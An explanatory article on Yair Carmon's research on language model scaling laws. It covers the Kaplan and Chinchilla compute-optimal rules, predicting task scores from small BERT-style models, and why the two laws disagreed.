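# Yair Carmon's work on scaling laws and predicting language model performance

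## What scaling laws predict, and two rival answers from 2020 and 2022

Yair Carmon is a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University who works on machine learning and on optimization, the mathematics of finding values that make a quantity as small or as large as possible. He took up his post in 2020, the year he completed his doctorate at Stanford, according to his university staff page, *Dr. Yair Carmon*. Most of the papers listed in his dblp bibliography, *Yair Carmon*, are theoretical studies of optimization. A smaller group concerns language models, which produce text by predicting one word piece after another. Three papers in that group study when cheap experiments on small models correctly predict what a larger and far more expensive model will do.

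Carmon's role varies by paper. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (Ivgi, Carmon and Berant, 2022) tested scaling-law predictions on nine language tasks. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) explained why two well-known rules for choosing a model's size disagreed. Carmon is listed last, the position usually given to the senior researcher. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) extended prediction to benchmark scores and to models trained on unusually large amounts of data. Carmon is one of its 25 authors and one of five who share equal credit for advising.

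### Loss, compute and the cost of a mistake

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. This is about 0.69 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss is the average penalty, and lower is better.

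A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to several training runs to predict a quantity such as loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power. Most scaling laws are power laws, which have the form y = k·x^p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k + p·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope p on logarithmic axes. Researchers can measure a handful of small models, draw the line and extend it to a model that nobody has trained yet.

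*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found such lines for loss against model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The slopes are shallow. When data and compute are plentiful, loss is proportional to model size to the power −0.076, so doubling the number of parameters cuts loss by only about 5%. The lines must eventually flatten because no model can predict natural text perfectly. Later laws therefore include a constant term for the loss that no amount of training removes.

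In this literature, compute means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about C = 6·N·D operations. For each token, processing takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The papers differ on which parameters N includes, which matters a good deal for very small models but hardly at all for the largest.

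Scaling laws matter in practice because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they have to choose its settings in advance. Gadre and colleagues describe the usual workflow, in which developers try out ideas in small experiments, extrapolate the results with scaling laws and spend the large budget only on the recipe that looks best. This workflow depends on accurate extrapolation, but scaling laws are empirical regularities that may break down beyond the range of past experience, according to the same safety report. Even within that range, a small error in the fitted exponent causes a larger error in the prediction the further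 it extends beyond the data. If the true exponent differs from the fitted one by 0.1, a prediction that reaches a thousand times beyond the data is off by a factor of two.

### How large should the model be?

For a fixed compute budget C, choosing the model size N also determines the number of training tokens D, because C = 6·N·D. A model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. A very small model has too few parameters to make use of all the text it is trained on, while a very large one stops training before it has learned much. The size with the lowest loss lies somewhere in between. Researchers write this compute-optimal size as N*(C) and usually assume that it grows as a power of the budget, N* ∝ C^a. The 2020 and 2022 papers disagreed about the value of the size exponent a.

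The exponent a determines how the best number of training tokens per parameter changes with compute. The compute-optimal number of tokens is D* = C/(6·N*), which grows as C^(1−a). Dividing by N* gives D*/N* = C/(6·N*²), which changes as C^(1−2a). If a is 0.5, this exponent is zero and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. With ten times the compute, a developer should then make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. If a is larger than 0.5, tokens per parameter should fall as budgets grow. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the ratio by a factor of nearly three at a = 0.73, and almost six at a = 0.88. Even a modest difference in a therefore leads to very different models once budgets have grown a thousandfold.

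### The 2020 answer: mostly larger models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and looked for the best model size at each level of compute. Porian and colleagues report that the line through the raw measurements has a size exponent of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues did not consider this their best estimate, because they knew they had wasted compute by using the same batch size (the number of tokens a model processes before each parameter update) for most runs. They therefore estimated how much compute each result would have needed with a sufficiently small batch, which lowered the exponent to 0.73. A separate calculation from the formula they had fitted to their training curves gave 0.71.

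Either figure implies that most of any increase in compute should go to a larger model, with data added slowly and training stopped well before the loss levels off. To work out how to divide compute, Kaplan and colleagues used a formula in which the part of the loss that further training can remove shrinks very quickly, as the number of training steps to the power −0.76. Under this formula, long training soon brings little further improvement, and extra compute does more good in a larger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that in the paper's separate laws for data and model size, loss falls faster with data (exponent 0.095) than with parameters (0.076). Those exponents would seem to favour data, but each law describes models limited by one factor alone.

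The field moved in this direction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues write that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, including Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion). Developers trained these three on roughly the same amount of text as GPT-3, so tokens per parameter fell to about 1.1 for Gopher and 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG. They did not follow the law exactly, however. At the compute budget of Megatron-Turing NLG, the adjusted law gives a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters, twice the size of the real one.

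### The 2022 answer: model and data together

Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, studied the same question using more than 400 training runs, with models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different durations each and picked the run with the lowest loss at every level of compute, which gave a = 0.50. Next, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each one, and found the size that minimized the loss for each budget, which gave a = 0.49.

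Their third method was to fit a single formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, the second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data. Under a fixed compute budget, enlarging the model shrinks the second term and raises the third. Total loss is lowest where a small proportional change in N changes both terms by the same amount, so α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6·N) and solving for N gives a power law in C with exponent a = β/(α+β). If loss responds equally to parameters and data, α equals β and a is exactly 0.5. The fitted values of α and β gave a = 0.46.

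The three estimates agree well on the exponent but less well on the number of tokens per parameter. The first method puts the optimum close to 20 at every size: about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 1.5 trillion for 67 billion. The third puts the best model for Gopher's compute budget at only 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) refitted the same formula to the 2022 data using three different counts of the models' parameters, which differed by as much as 15.2 percent, and the optimum came out near 20 each time. They trained no new models, so this checks the analysis of the 2022 data but does not test the law on new data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites several new tests by other groups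 that also found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, though one found that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction at full scale. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. They called it Chinchilla, and the law is now known by that name too. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 subjects and did worse in four. It also scored higher than Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tasks they compared, although that model was more than seven times larger and had used more compute.

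The comparison with Gopher is the most informative because the budgets match. It is still imperfect, because Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data sources. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledge that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale. Two runs are enough to show that about one token per parameter was far too few at this budget, but not that 20 is exactly right or that the exponent is 0.5. The evidence for those claims comes from the 400 smaller runs.

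### Both laws at Chinchilla's budget

Chinchilla's training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion operations, or 5.88×10²³. Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop-days, units of 8.64×10¹⁹ operations, which is what a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second completes in a day. In those units the budget is about 6,800. Their raw law is

N* = 1.6×10⁹ · (C / 8.64×10¹⁹)^0.88

Raising 6,800 to the power 0.88 gives about 2,360, and multiplying by 1.6 billion gives 3.8 trillion parameters. Dividing the compute budget by six times the number of parameters gives only 26 billion tokens. The adjusted law has the same form, with a coefficient of 1.3×10⁹ and an exponent of 0.73.

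| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw 2020 law (a = 0.88) | 3.8 trillion | 26 billion | 0.007 |
| Adjusted 2020 law (a = 0.73) | 0.8 trillion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Chinchilla, as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The raw law gives a model 54 times larger than Chinchilla, and even the adjusted law gives one about 12 times larger. Chinchilla's budget, however, lies far outside the data Kaplan and colleagues had, and the raw prediction is about 2,500 times the size of the largest model they trained. They had also noticed that their laws contradict one another at very large scale, because the loss predicted from compute eventually drops below what is achievable with so little training text. They estimated that this happens at around 10,000 petaflop-days, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and expected their laws to fail at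 or before that point. Chinchilla's budget is well within that range.

The two groups had already measured different slopes in their smaller runs, so distance alone does not explain their disagreement. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that it arose because the 2020 runs had not matched the learning rate schedule to the length of training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but Porian and colleagues noted in 2024 that Hoffmann's group had not shown that it changes the size exponent. Porian and colleagues knew of no other explanation in the literature at the time.

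## The 2022 test: can very small models predict a larger one, task by task?

The laws from 2020 and 2022 predict loss, but most people who train a language model want it for particular tasks. Ivgi and colleagues tested whether researchers with little computing power could predict performance on those tasks. Most earlier work used models with at least 5 million parameters and often reported only average scores across groups of tasks. Ivgi and colleagues started with models of about 10,000 parameters and examined nine tasks separately.

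### Eight small models and one held back

The models resemble BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole passage at once and learns by guessing hidden tokens, so the loss here is the average penalty for predicting hidden tokens rather than the next token. Ivgi and colleagues trained each model this way on Wikipedia (pretraining), then trained it further on examples of a single task (fine-tuning).

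The main series has eight models with one to eight layers, the steps in which a model processes text. Width grows in proportion to depth, so the number of parameters grows with the cube of the number of layers, from 12,288 at one layer to 6.3 million at eight. These counts exclude the parameters that represent individual words. The target was a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, the size of the standard BERT-Base. It was not used in any fit and is about 14 times larger than the largest model that was.

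For each task, they defined the task error as one minus the score. They fine-tuned every model five times with different random seeds and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of task error and model size:

ln(1 − score) = α·ln N + β

A negative slope α means the task error shrinks as models grow. They estimated each line's uncertainty with a bootstrap, refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data. For each resample, they drew model sizes with replacement, then drew runs with replacement within each chosen size. The middle 95% of the results gave the confidence interval. They drew sizes first because they had pretrained each model only once. Five fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model share any chance variation from its pretraining, so resampling all the runs individually would have made the intervals too narrow.

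### Clean lines for loss, uneven ones for tasks

Pretraining loss followed a power law almost perfectly, with R² of at least 0.996, for two training objectives and two model shapes, the main series and a second one with models twice as wide for their depth. The narrower shape has lower loss among the smallest models, but the wider shape's loss falls slightly faster with size. The fitted lines cross, so the wider shape may end up with lower loss, but the confidence intervals overlap too much at larger sizes to tell.

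The tasks varied far more. The table shows the fit Ivgi and colleagues reported on the eight small models and their prediction for the held-back one. The last column gives the difference between the predicted and measured scores as a percentage of the measured score.

| Task | What the model must do | Training examples | R² | Predicted score | Measured score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
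| SQuAD 1.1 | Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | 0.998 | 0.893 | 0.880 | +1.4% |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 98,175 | 0.971 | 0.769 | 0.790 | −2.6% |
| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence answers a question | 104,743 | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.905 | +1.3% |
| SST-2 | Label a film review as positive or negative | 67,349 | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.906 | −0.2% |
| RACE | Answer multiple-choice reading questions | 87,866 | 0.916 | 0.561 | 0.618 | −9.2% |
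| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,551 | 0.845 | 0.305 | 0.369 | −17.5% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | As SQuAD 1.1, but some questions have no answer | 130,319 | 0.797 | 0.685 | 0.776 | −11.7% |
| MRPC | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 3,668 | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.841 | −4.9% |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a passage | 9,427 | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.715 | −0.9% |

Ivgi and colleagues conjectured that tasks scale more cleanly when they resemble pretraining and have more training data. The four tasks with the best fits can all be rewritten as filling in a blank, for example "The sentiment in this review is ___". RACE, which is multiple-choice, fits less well despite having plenty of data. All three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples had an R² below 0.85.

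SQuAD 2.0 has more data than any other task but still fits poorly. They suspected its unanswerable questions and its scoring method, which picks, after the fact, the best possible threshold for declining to answer. When they rescored the same models on only the answerable questions, using the SQuAD 1.1 measure, R² rose from 0.797 to 0.915. That supports their suspicion but leaves part of the gap to SQuAD 1.1 unexplained. Nine tasks are also too few to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of closeness to pretraining. Other models also scale unevenly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks.

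Some tasks also seem to need a minimum model size. On MRPC, only models with at least four layers did significantly better than chance. Models below such a threshold all score about the same, which flattens the fitted line and makes the prediction for a large model too low. Leaving out the one-layer model raised R² from 0.916 to 0.974 on RACE, from 0.797 to 0.917 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 0.763 to 0.849 on MRPC. It also reduced the prediction errors on these tasks, for example from 9.2% to 4.5% on RACE. But dropping small models did not help on every task. It lowered R² from 0.965 to 0.876 on QNLI and raised the prediction error from 2.6% to 4.0% on MNLI.

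### How good were the predictions?

Ivgi and colleagues first used models with one to six layers to predict the performance of models with seven and eight. The average error was 0.6% on SQuAD 1.1 and at most 2.5% on six of the nine tasks. For the much larger held-back model, the prediction was within 3% on all four tasks where R² was at least 0.95. They therefore suggested, as a rule of thumb, that predictions are reliable when R² is at least 0.95.

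These percentages compare scores, but the line predicts task error. On SQuAD 1.1, the predicted task error was 0.107 and the measured error was 0.120, so the prediction was 11% too low. Measured this way, the predictions were off by 10% on MNLI, 13% on QNLI and 1% on SST-2. The prediction for CoLA, the worst task in the table, was also off by only 10%, while the one for SQuAD 2.0 was off by 41%. The four well-fitted tasks were still predicted better as a group, but the division is less sharp than in the score comparison.

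The rule has other weaknesses. Ivgi and colleagues chose the threshold using the same nine tasks it sorts, and SST-2 only just passes. R² also depends on how much scores vary. The small models' scores on SST-2 ranged only from 79.4 to 88.5, so assuming that the large model would match the best small one would have been wrong by just over 2%. BoolQ has the lowest R² in the table but one of the best predictions, because nearly all its scores lie close together. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues more generally that a scaling law has to extrapolate accurately, which a close fit to the existing data does not guarantee.

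Seven of the nine predictions were too low. Ivgi and colleagues call these seven over-optimistic, apparently because of a reversed sign. Their formula subtracts the prediction from the measured score, so a negative result would mean that the prediction was too high, but the numbers in their table are the prediction minus the measured score. They took this as a hint that the large model had not finished training. Unfinished training would lower the measured scores, so it cannot explain predictions that were too low. A fully trained model would probably have scored even further above these predictions. The large model's shape may have contributed, since it has the wider proportions for which pretraining loss fell faster with size.

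### Tuning each size separately

Researchers often use the same hyperparameters for models of every size. To see how this affects a scaling law, Ivgi and colleagues fine-tuned their models once with the settings normally used for BERT-Base and once with the learning rate and training length tuned separately for each size and task.

On SQuAD 1.1, R² was 0.998 with tuning and 0.830 without it. Skipping the tuning also changed the slope from −0.22 to −0.30 and increased its uncertainty from ±0.01 to ±0.07. The borrowed settings suited large models, so the small ones performed worse than they could have. Their higher error made the fitted line steeper, which exaggerated the benefit of size. For a model 14 times larger, a slope of −0.22 predicts that 14^(−0.22), or 56%, of the task error will remain, while a slope of −0.30 predicts 45%. A developer who skipped the tuning would therefore overestimate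 how well the larger model would perform.

Tuning improved the fit on six tasks and worsened it on SST-2, RACE and BoolQ. Without tuning, though, only SST-2 would have met the 0.95 threshold.

Later work found a similar effect in pretraining. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size. With 4 configurations no law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune, with 7.9% of random configurations coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore tends to hurt small models more, which changes the slope of the fitted line. This is also part of why the Kaplan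 and Chinchilla laws disagreed.

Ivgi and colleagues got clean pretraining laws with much less effort. They found that a large batch, a low learning rate and long training brought every model to about the same loss as tuning did. Training until the loss stopped falling probably gave slower configurations time to catch up, which a fixed training budget does not allow.

### Choosing between two training objectives

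Developers often need to know which of two methods will be better at full size, and the exact scores matter less for that decision. Ivgi and colleagues used their small models to compare two ways of hiding tokens during pretraining. The standard objective hides tokens at random. In *PMI-Masking*, Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020) argued that this lets a model rely on shallow clues from neighbouring words, and proposed hiding whole groups of words that often occur together. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often words appear together than they would by chance.

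Predictions from the small models were correct about which objective would be better for the 85-million-parameter model on all four well-fitted tasks. On the other five, they were correct for three and wrong for CoLA and BoolQ. On CoLA, PMI masking had a predicted lead of 0.021 but trailed by 0.043.

In three of the four successes, the measured gap was tiny: 0.002 on MNLI and QNLI, and 0.001 on SST-2, which is less than one review in a test set of 872. Ivgi and colleagues had pretrained only one large model per objective, so a second run might have reversed the order. Because a result from one pretraining run may reflect that run rather than the method, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 BERT-Base models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Only SQuAD 1.1, with a predicted gap of 0.013 and a measured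 one of 0.011, is a reasonably clear success. Always predicting that PMI masking would win would also have been right on seven of the nine tasks.

### Detecting unfinished training

Ivgi and colleagues could also use the clean pretraining laws to spot models they had stopped training too early. They stopped pretraining once the loss had gone 1,500 updates without improving. In several cases, this left a model with a higher loss than the line through the other sizes predicted. When they trained longer, the loss began to fall again and settled at the predicted value. Loss can stay level for a long time before it improves, so "trained until convergence" means little unless researchers say how long they waited.

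They extended the wait to 7,500 updates for the 85-million-parameter model, but its pretraining loss still ended slightly above the line. Its PMI version also scored about 79 on SQuAD 2.0, while Levine and colleagues had reported 81.4 for a model of the same size trained for four times as many updates and on more text. Both results suggest that the target was under-trained, regardless of the signs in the prediction table. The check risks circular reasoning, because if researchers extend only the runs that lie above the line, the improved fit is no longer independent evidence for the law.

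Later researchers applied the idea to the whole course of training. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, showed that, with suitable settings, the loss curves of different-sized models coincide once each is divided by its final loss. In a 1.8-billion-parameter run, a departure from the shared curve exposed a numerical fault well before the loss began to rise. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that poorly scaled hyperparameters can visibly separate the curves even when they barely worsen the final losses.

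### Cost and limits

The eight small models have 16 million parameters in total and the target has 85 million, so if every model sees the same amount of text, training all eight takes about a fifth of the compute. But the small models needed longer fine-tuning, and each had to be tuned. After counting this extra compute across the nine tasks, Ivgi and colleagues measured a 2.5-fold saving, so they put the benefit at 2.5 to 5 times for a target about ten times larger. They expected a greater saving at larger scales but did not test this. The saving also grows if larger models get proportionally more data. Under that assumption, Lourie and colleagues calculated in 2026 that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

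The saving is useful only if the prediction is good enough to act on, and five of the nine tasks failed the paper's own test. A researcher learns which tasks fail only after completing the small runs.

Ivgi and colleagues state several limits of their study. They had no evidence about much larger models, and even their target model was about 2,000 times smaller than GPT-3. They tested only BERT-style models, on English tasks that did not require generating text. They also could not explain why some tasks follow a scaling law and others do not. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) has since reported power laws for benchmark accuracy in models with up to 17 billion parameters.

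## Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws disagreed: the 2024 explanation

In work presented at NeurIPS 2024, Porian and colleagues reproduced the Kaplan law and then corrected suspect choices one at a time to find the cause of the disagreement. The corrections lowered the size exponent from 0.835 to 0.497, almost exactly Chinchilla's 0.5.

### How they measured the exponent

Carmon and his co-authors analysed more than 900 training runs, with models in 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used two collections of web text. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens and resembles the data behind the Kaplan law, while RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens and resembles roughly half of Chinchilla's data.

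They compared the models at 12 compute budgets, each double the one before, from 1.25×10¹⁶ to 2.56×10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, they drew a smooth U-shaped curve of loss against model size through the measured losses and took its lowest point as the best size, much as in Chinchilla's second method. They repeated this many times with random noise added to the losses to see how far chance could move the lowest point. They then fitted a power law to the best sizes to get the size exponent.

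| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate decay added | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β2 tuned by model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

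The last column gives the range across budgets. In the reproduction of Kaplan's setup, the best number of tokens per parameter fell almost 200-fold as budgets grew, but with the final correction it hardly changed from one budget to another.

### Three problems that affect small models most

The first problem was that Kaplan and colleagues left the model's output layer out of both model size and compute. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens, it holds 4.8 million of the smallest model's 5.2 million parameters, but only 8% of the largest model's. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings, the table that converts tokens into numbers, and Porian and colleagues suggest that they dropped the output layer too because it shared its parameters with that table. Looking up an entry in the table takes almost no compute,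 but the output layer needs a full multiplication for every token.

Leaving the layer out understates the size and compute of the smallest model by a factor of about 16, but those of the largest by a factor of only 1.09. On logarithmic axes, dividing size and compute by the same factor moves a point down along a line of slope 1. The smallest models move farthest, so the slope of the fitted line, which is the exponent, gets closer to 1. Counting the layer lowered the exponent from 0.835 to 0.706.

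The second problem was warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 updates of 2¹⁹ tokens each, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters trains on only 100 million tokens, so training would end with the learning rate at about 6% of its full value. Small models therefore needed far more text than usual to get past warmup. At a fixed budget, more text means a smaller model, so the estimated best sizes at low budgets were too small, which made the line too steep.

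Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters, which brought the exponent down to 0.602. The exact length matters little. In a test on a model with 108 million parameters, warmups from a quarter of this length to eight times this length gave losses within 0.018 of each other.

The third problem was using the same hyperparameters at every model size, especially the same batch size. A model trained on 100 million tokens in batches of 2¹⁹ tokens gets only about 190 updates. Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73 already corrected for this by calculation, but Porian and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters directly, with 642 runs on six model sizes up to 221 million parameters. They gave the smallest model a batch of about 41,000 tokens, which allows about 2,400 updates on the same 100 million tokens. They then fitted power laws to the best settings and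 used them to set the hyperparameters for all 16 model sizes. In these fits, batch size grows as N^0.703 and learning rate falls as N^−0.36.

They also had to tune β2, a setting of the AdamW optimizer. AdamW scales each parameter's updates using a running average of its squared gradients, and β2 controls how far back that average reaches, roughly 20 updates at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Small batches give noisier gradients, which need a longer average. With β2 fixed at 0.95, small batches performed poorly, and the best batch sizes for the small models no longer followed the trend.

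With these settings the exponent was 0.497, and extending the line to Chinchilla's compute budget gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. The settings also worked on OpenWebText2, although Porian and colleagues had tuned them only on RefinedWeb.

They then ran the tuned models with Kaplan's long warmup and parameter count restored, and got an exponent of 0.717, close to the adjusted Kaplan exponent. This is good evidence that the 2020 adjustment had corrected for the batch size but not for the warmup or the parameter count. Tuning also lowered the exponent by about as much before the other corrections (0.118) as after them (0.105).

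### Why learning rate decay was not the cause

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning rate schedule. Most developers lower the learning rate during training, often along a cosine curve, so that it is close to zero at the end. Kaplan and colleagues set theirs to reach zero after 131 billion tokens. The compute-optimal runs in the reproduction all ended before 10 billion tokens, when the rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Hoffmann's group was therefore right that the schedule was too long for these runs.

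When Porian and colleagues matched the learning rate decay to the length of training, the exponent fell only from 0.602 to 0.571. They trained a separate run for each combination of model and budget, with the learning rate falling to 1% of its peak by the end of each run. The tuned models then reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate after warmup, so matching the decay was neither sufficient nor necessary to produce the Chinchilla exponent.

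Learning rate decay lowers the loss. A 108-million-parameter model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens reached 3.442 with cosine decay and untuned settings, compared with 3.532 with a constant rate and tuned settings. The benefit grew with compute. But the best model size depends on how models of different sizes compare at the same budget, so a change that helps all of them by similar amounts doesn't affect it. The long warmup and large batches mostly hurt the low-budget runs, where correcting each one lowered the loss by up to 0.5.

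The refutation depends on what Hoffmann and colleagues meant by the learning rate schedule. A schedule includes warmup as well as decay, and on that broader reading they were partly right. Porian and colleagues argue that Hoffmann and colleagues meant decay, because the experiment Hoffmann and colleagues cited varied only the decay and later papers understood them that way.

### A larger run, the cost and the limits

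To test their fitted laws, Porian and colleagues used them to choose the size, batch size and learning rate of a 901-million-parameter model. They trained it with about 8×10¹⁹ operations, three times their largest previous budget. Its loss was 2.943, in line with the trend from the smaller runs. They also tried 12 other combinations of batch size and learning rate. None did better, though halving the learning rate gave nearly the same loss, 2.947. They found that only the tuned models produced a loss curve that extrapolated well, so they suggest that a predictable trend in loss is a sign of well-chosen hyperparameters.

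The whole project took 3.03×10²¹ operations, about 0.5% of Chinchilla's training compute, and 22,300 GPU hours. Measuring the exponent once took 1.54×10²⁰ operations with a constant learning rate and 2.99×10²⁰ with cosine decay. Cosine decay took more because each run gives a usable loss only at its end, whereas a constant-rate run gives one at every compute budget it passes. The tuning used another 2.04×10²⁰ operations, although Carmon and his coauthors estimate that tuning on models of up to 57 million parameters would have led to similar settings with 1.44×10¹⁹.

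They released their data, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 238 of their measurements in place of Kaplan's original results, which are not public.

Even the largest run used about 1/7,000 of Chinchilla's compute, so the agreement with Chinchilla's size depends on a long extrapolation. Counting the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, raises the predicted size at Chinchilla's compute budget by about 16 billion parameters. All three problems shrink as models and training runs grow. The output layer becomes a negligible share of the model, any fixed warmup eventually becomes short enough, and large models are less sensitive to their settings. The findings therefore matter most to researchers who have to draw conclusions from small runs.

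The study also concerns only loss, and most of the abilities people want from language models do not appear in models this small. Loss can be a poor guide to ability even in large models. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), on an 80-billion-parameter model, reports that loss on held-out training data predicted benchmark rankings poorly.

### A second explanation from the same month

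Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of the same answer independently, mostly by calculation. They started from Chinchilla's loss formula and asked what Kaplan's group would have measured if that formula were true. To do so, they needed to relate the total number of parameters to the number without embeddings:

total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

Here N is the parameter count without embeddings. The cube root arises because N grows with the cube of the model's width if depth grows in proportion to width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to width. The two are equal at about 10 million parameters each, well inside the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

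Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a power law using Kaplan's parameter count, which excludes embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published estimate of Chinchilla's constants they used. They also trained five tiny models, with up to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 under different learning-rate decay schedules when each model had its own best learning rate, but was 0.58 when all the models shared one. These results support what Porian and colleagues found about decay and tuning.

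Pearce and Song did not find the warmup problem, and their main method was unlikely to reveal it. They generated artificial curves from Chinchilla's formula, which describes models trained with Chinchilla's methods, so the curves don't reflect faults in Kaplan's training. Pearce and Song were also trying to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73 rather than the raw 0.88.

The two papers differ on how much of the disagreement the counting explains. In Pearce and Song's calculation, it raises the exponent by 0.27 with one set of constants, from 0.51 to 0.78, which is enough to account for the whole adjusted law. In Porian's experiments, it raises the exponent by 0.13. The experiments are stronger evidence on this point because they reproduce Kaplan's training at roughly its original scale. Pearce and Song regard the two accounts as complementary, and *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) credits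 both papers with largely explaining the disagreement.

### Do the best settings depend on data as well?

Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla recommends. This could have favoured the Chinchilla law, since models trained at other ratios had to use settings chosen for this one. To check for this, the team used losses recorded during the tuning runs to estimate the loss that ideal settings would have given at each ratio. With these estimates, the exponent changed by less than 0.032, so the choice of ratio probably did not produce the result.

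The fixed ratio of data to model size limits the laws for batch size and learning rate. Because the two always grow together, one cannot tell from these runs which of them the best settings depend on. Two later projects varied them separately. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models and derived what they call the Step Law. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. Jenia Jitsev co-authored both this paper and Porian's.

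The table shows how the best settings change under each law when the model, the data or both become ten times larger.

| Law | Model ×10 | Data ×10 | Both ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues | Batch ×5.0, rate ×0.44 | No change | Batch ×5.0, rate ×0.44 |
| Li and colleagues | Batch unchanged, rate ×0.19 | Batch ×3.7, rate ×2.0 | Batch ×3.7, rate ×0.39 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | Batch ×1.4, rate ×0.38 | Batch ×2.9, rate ×1.2 | Batch ×4.0, rate ×0.47 |

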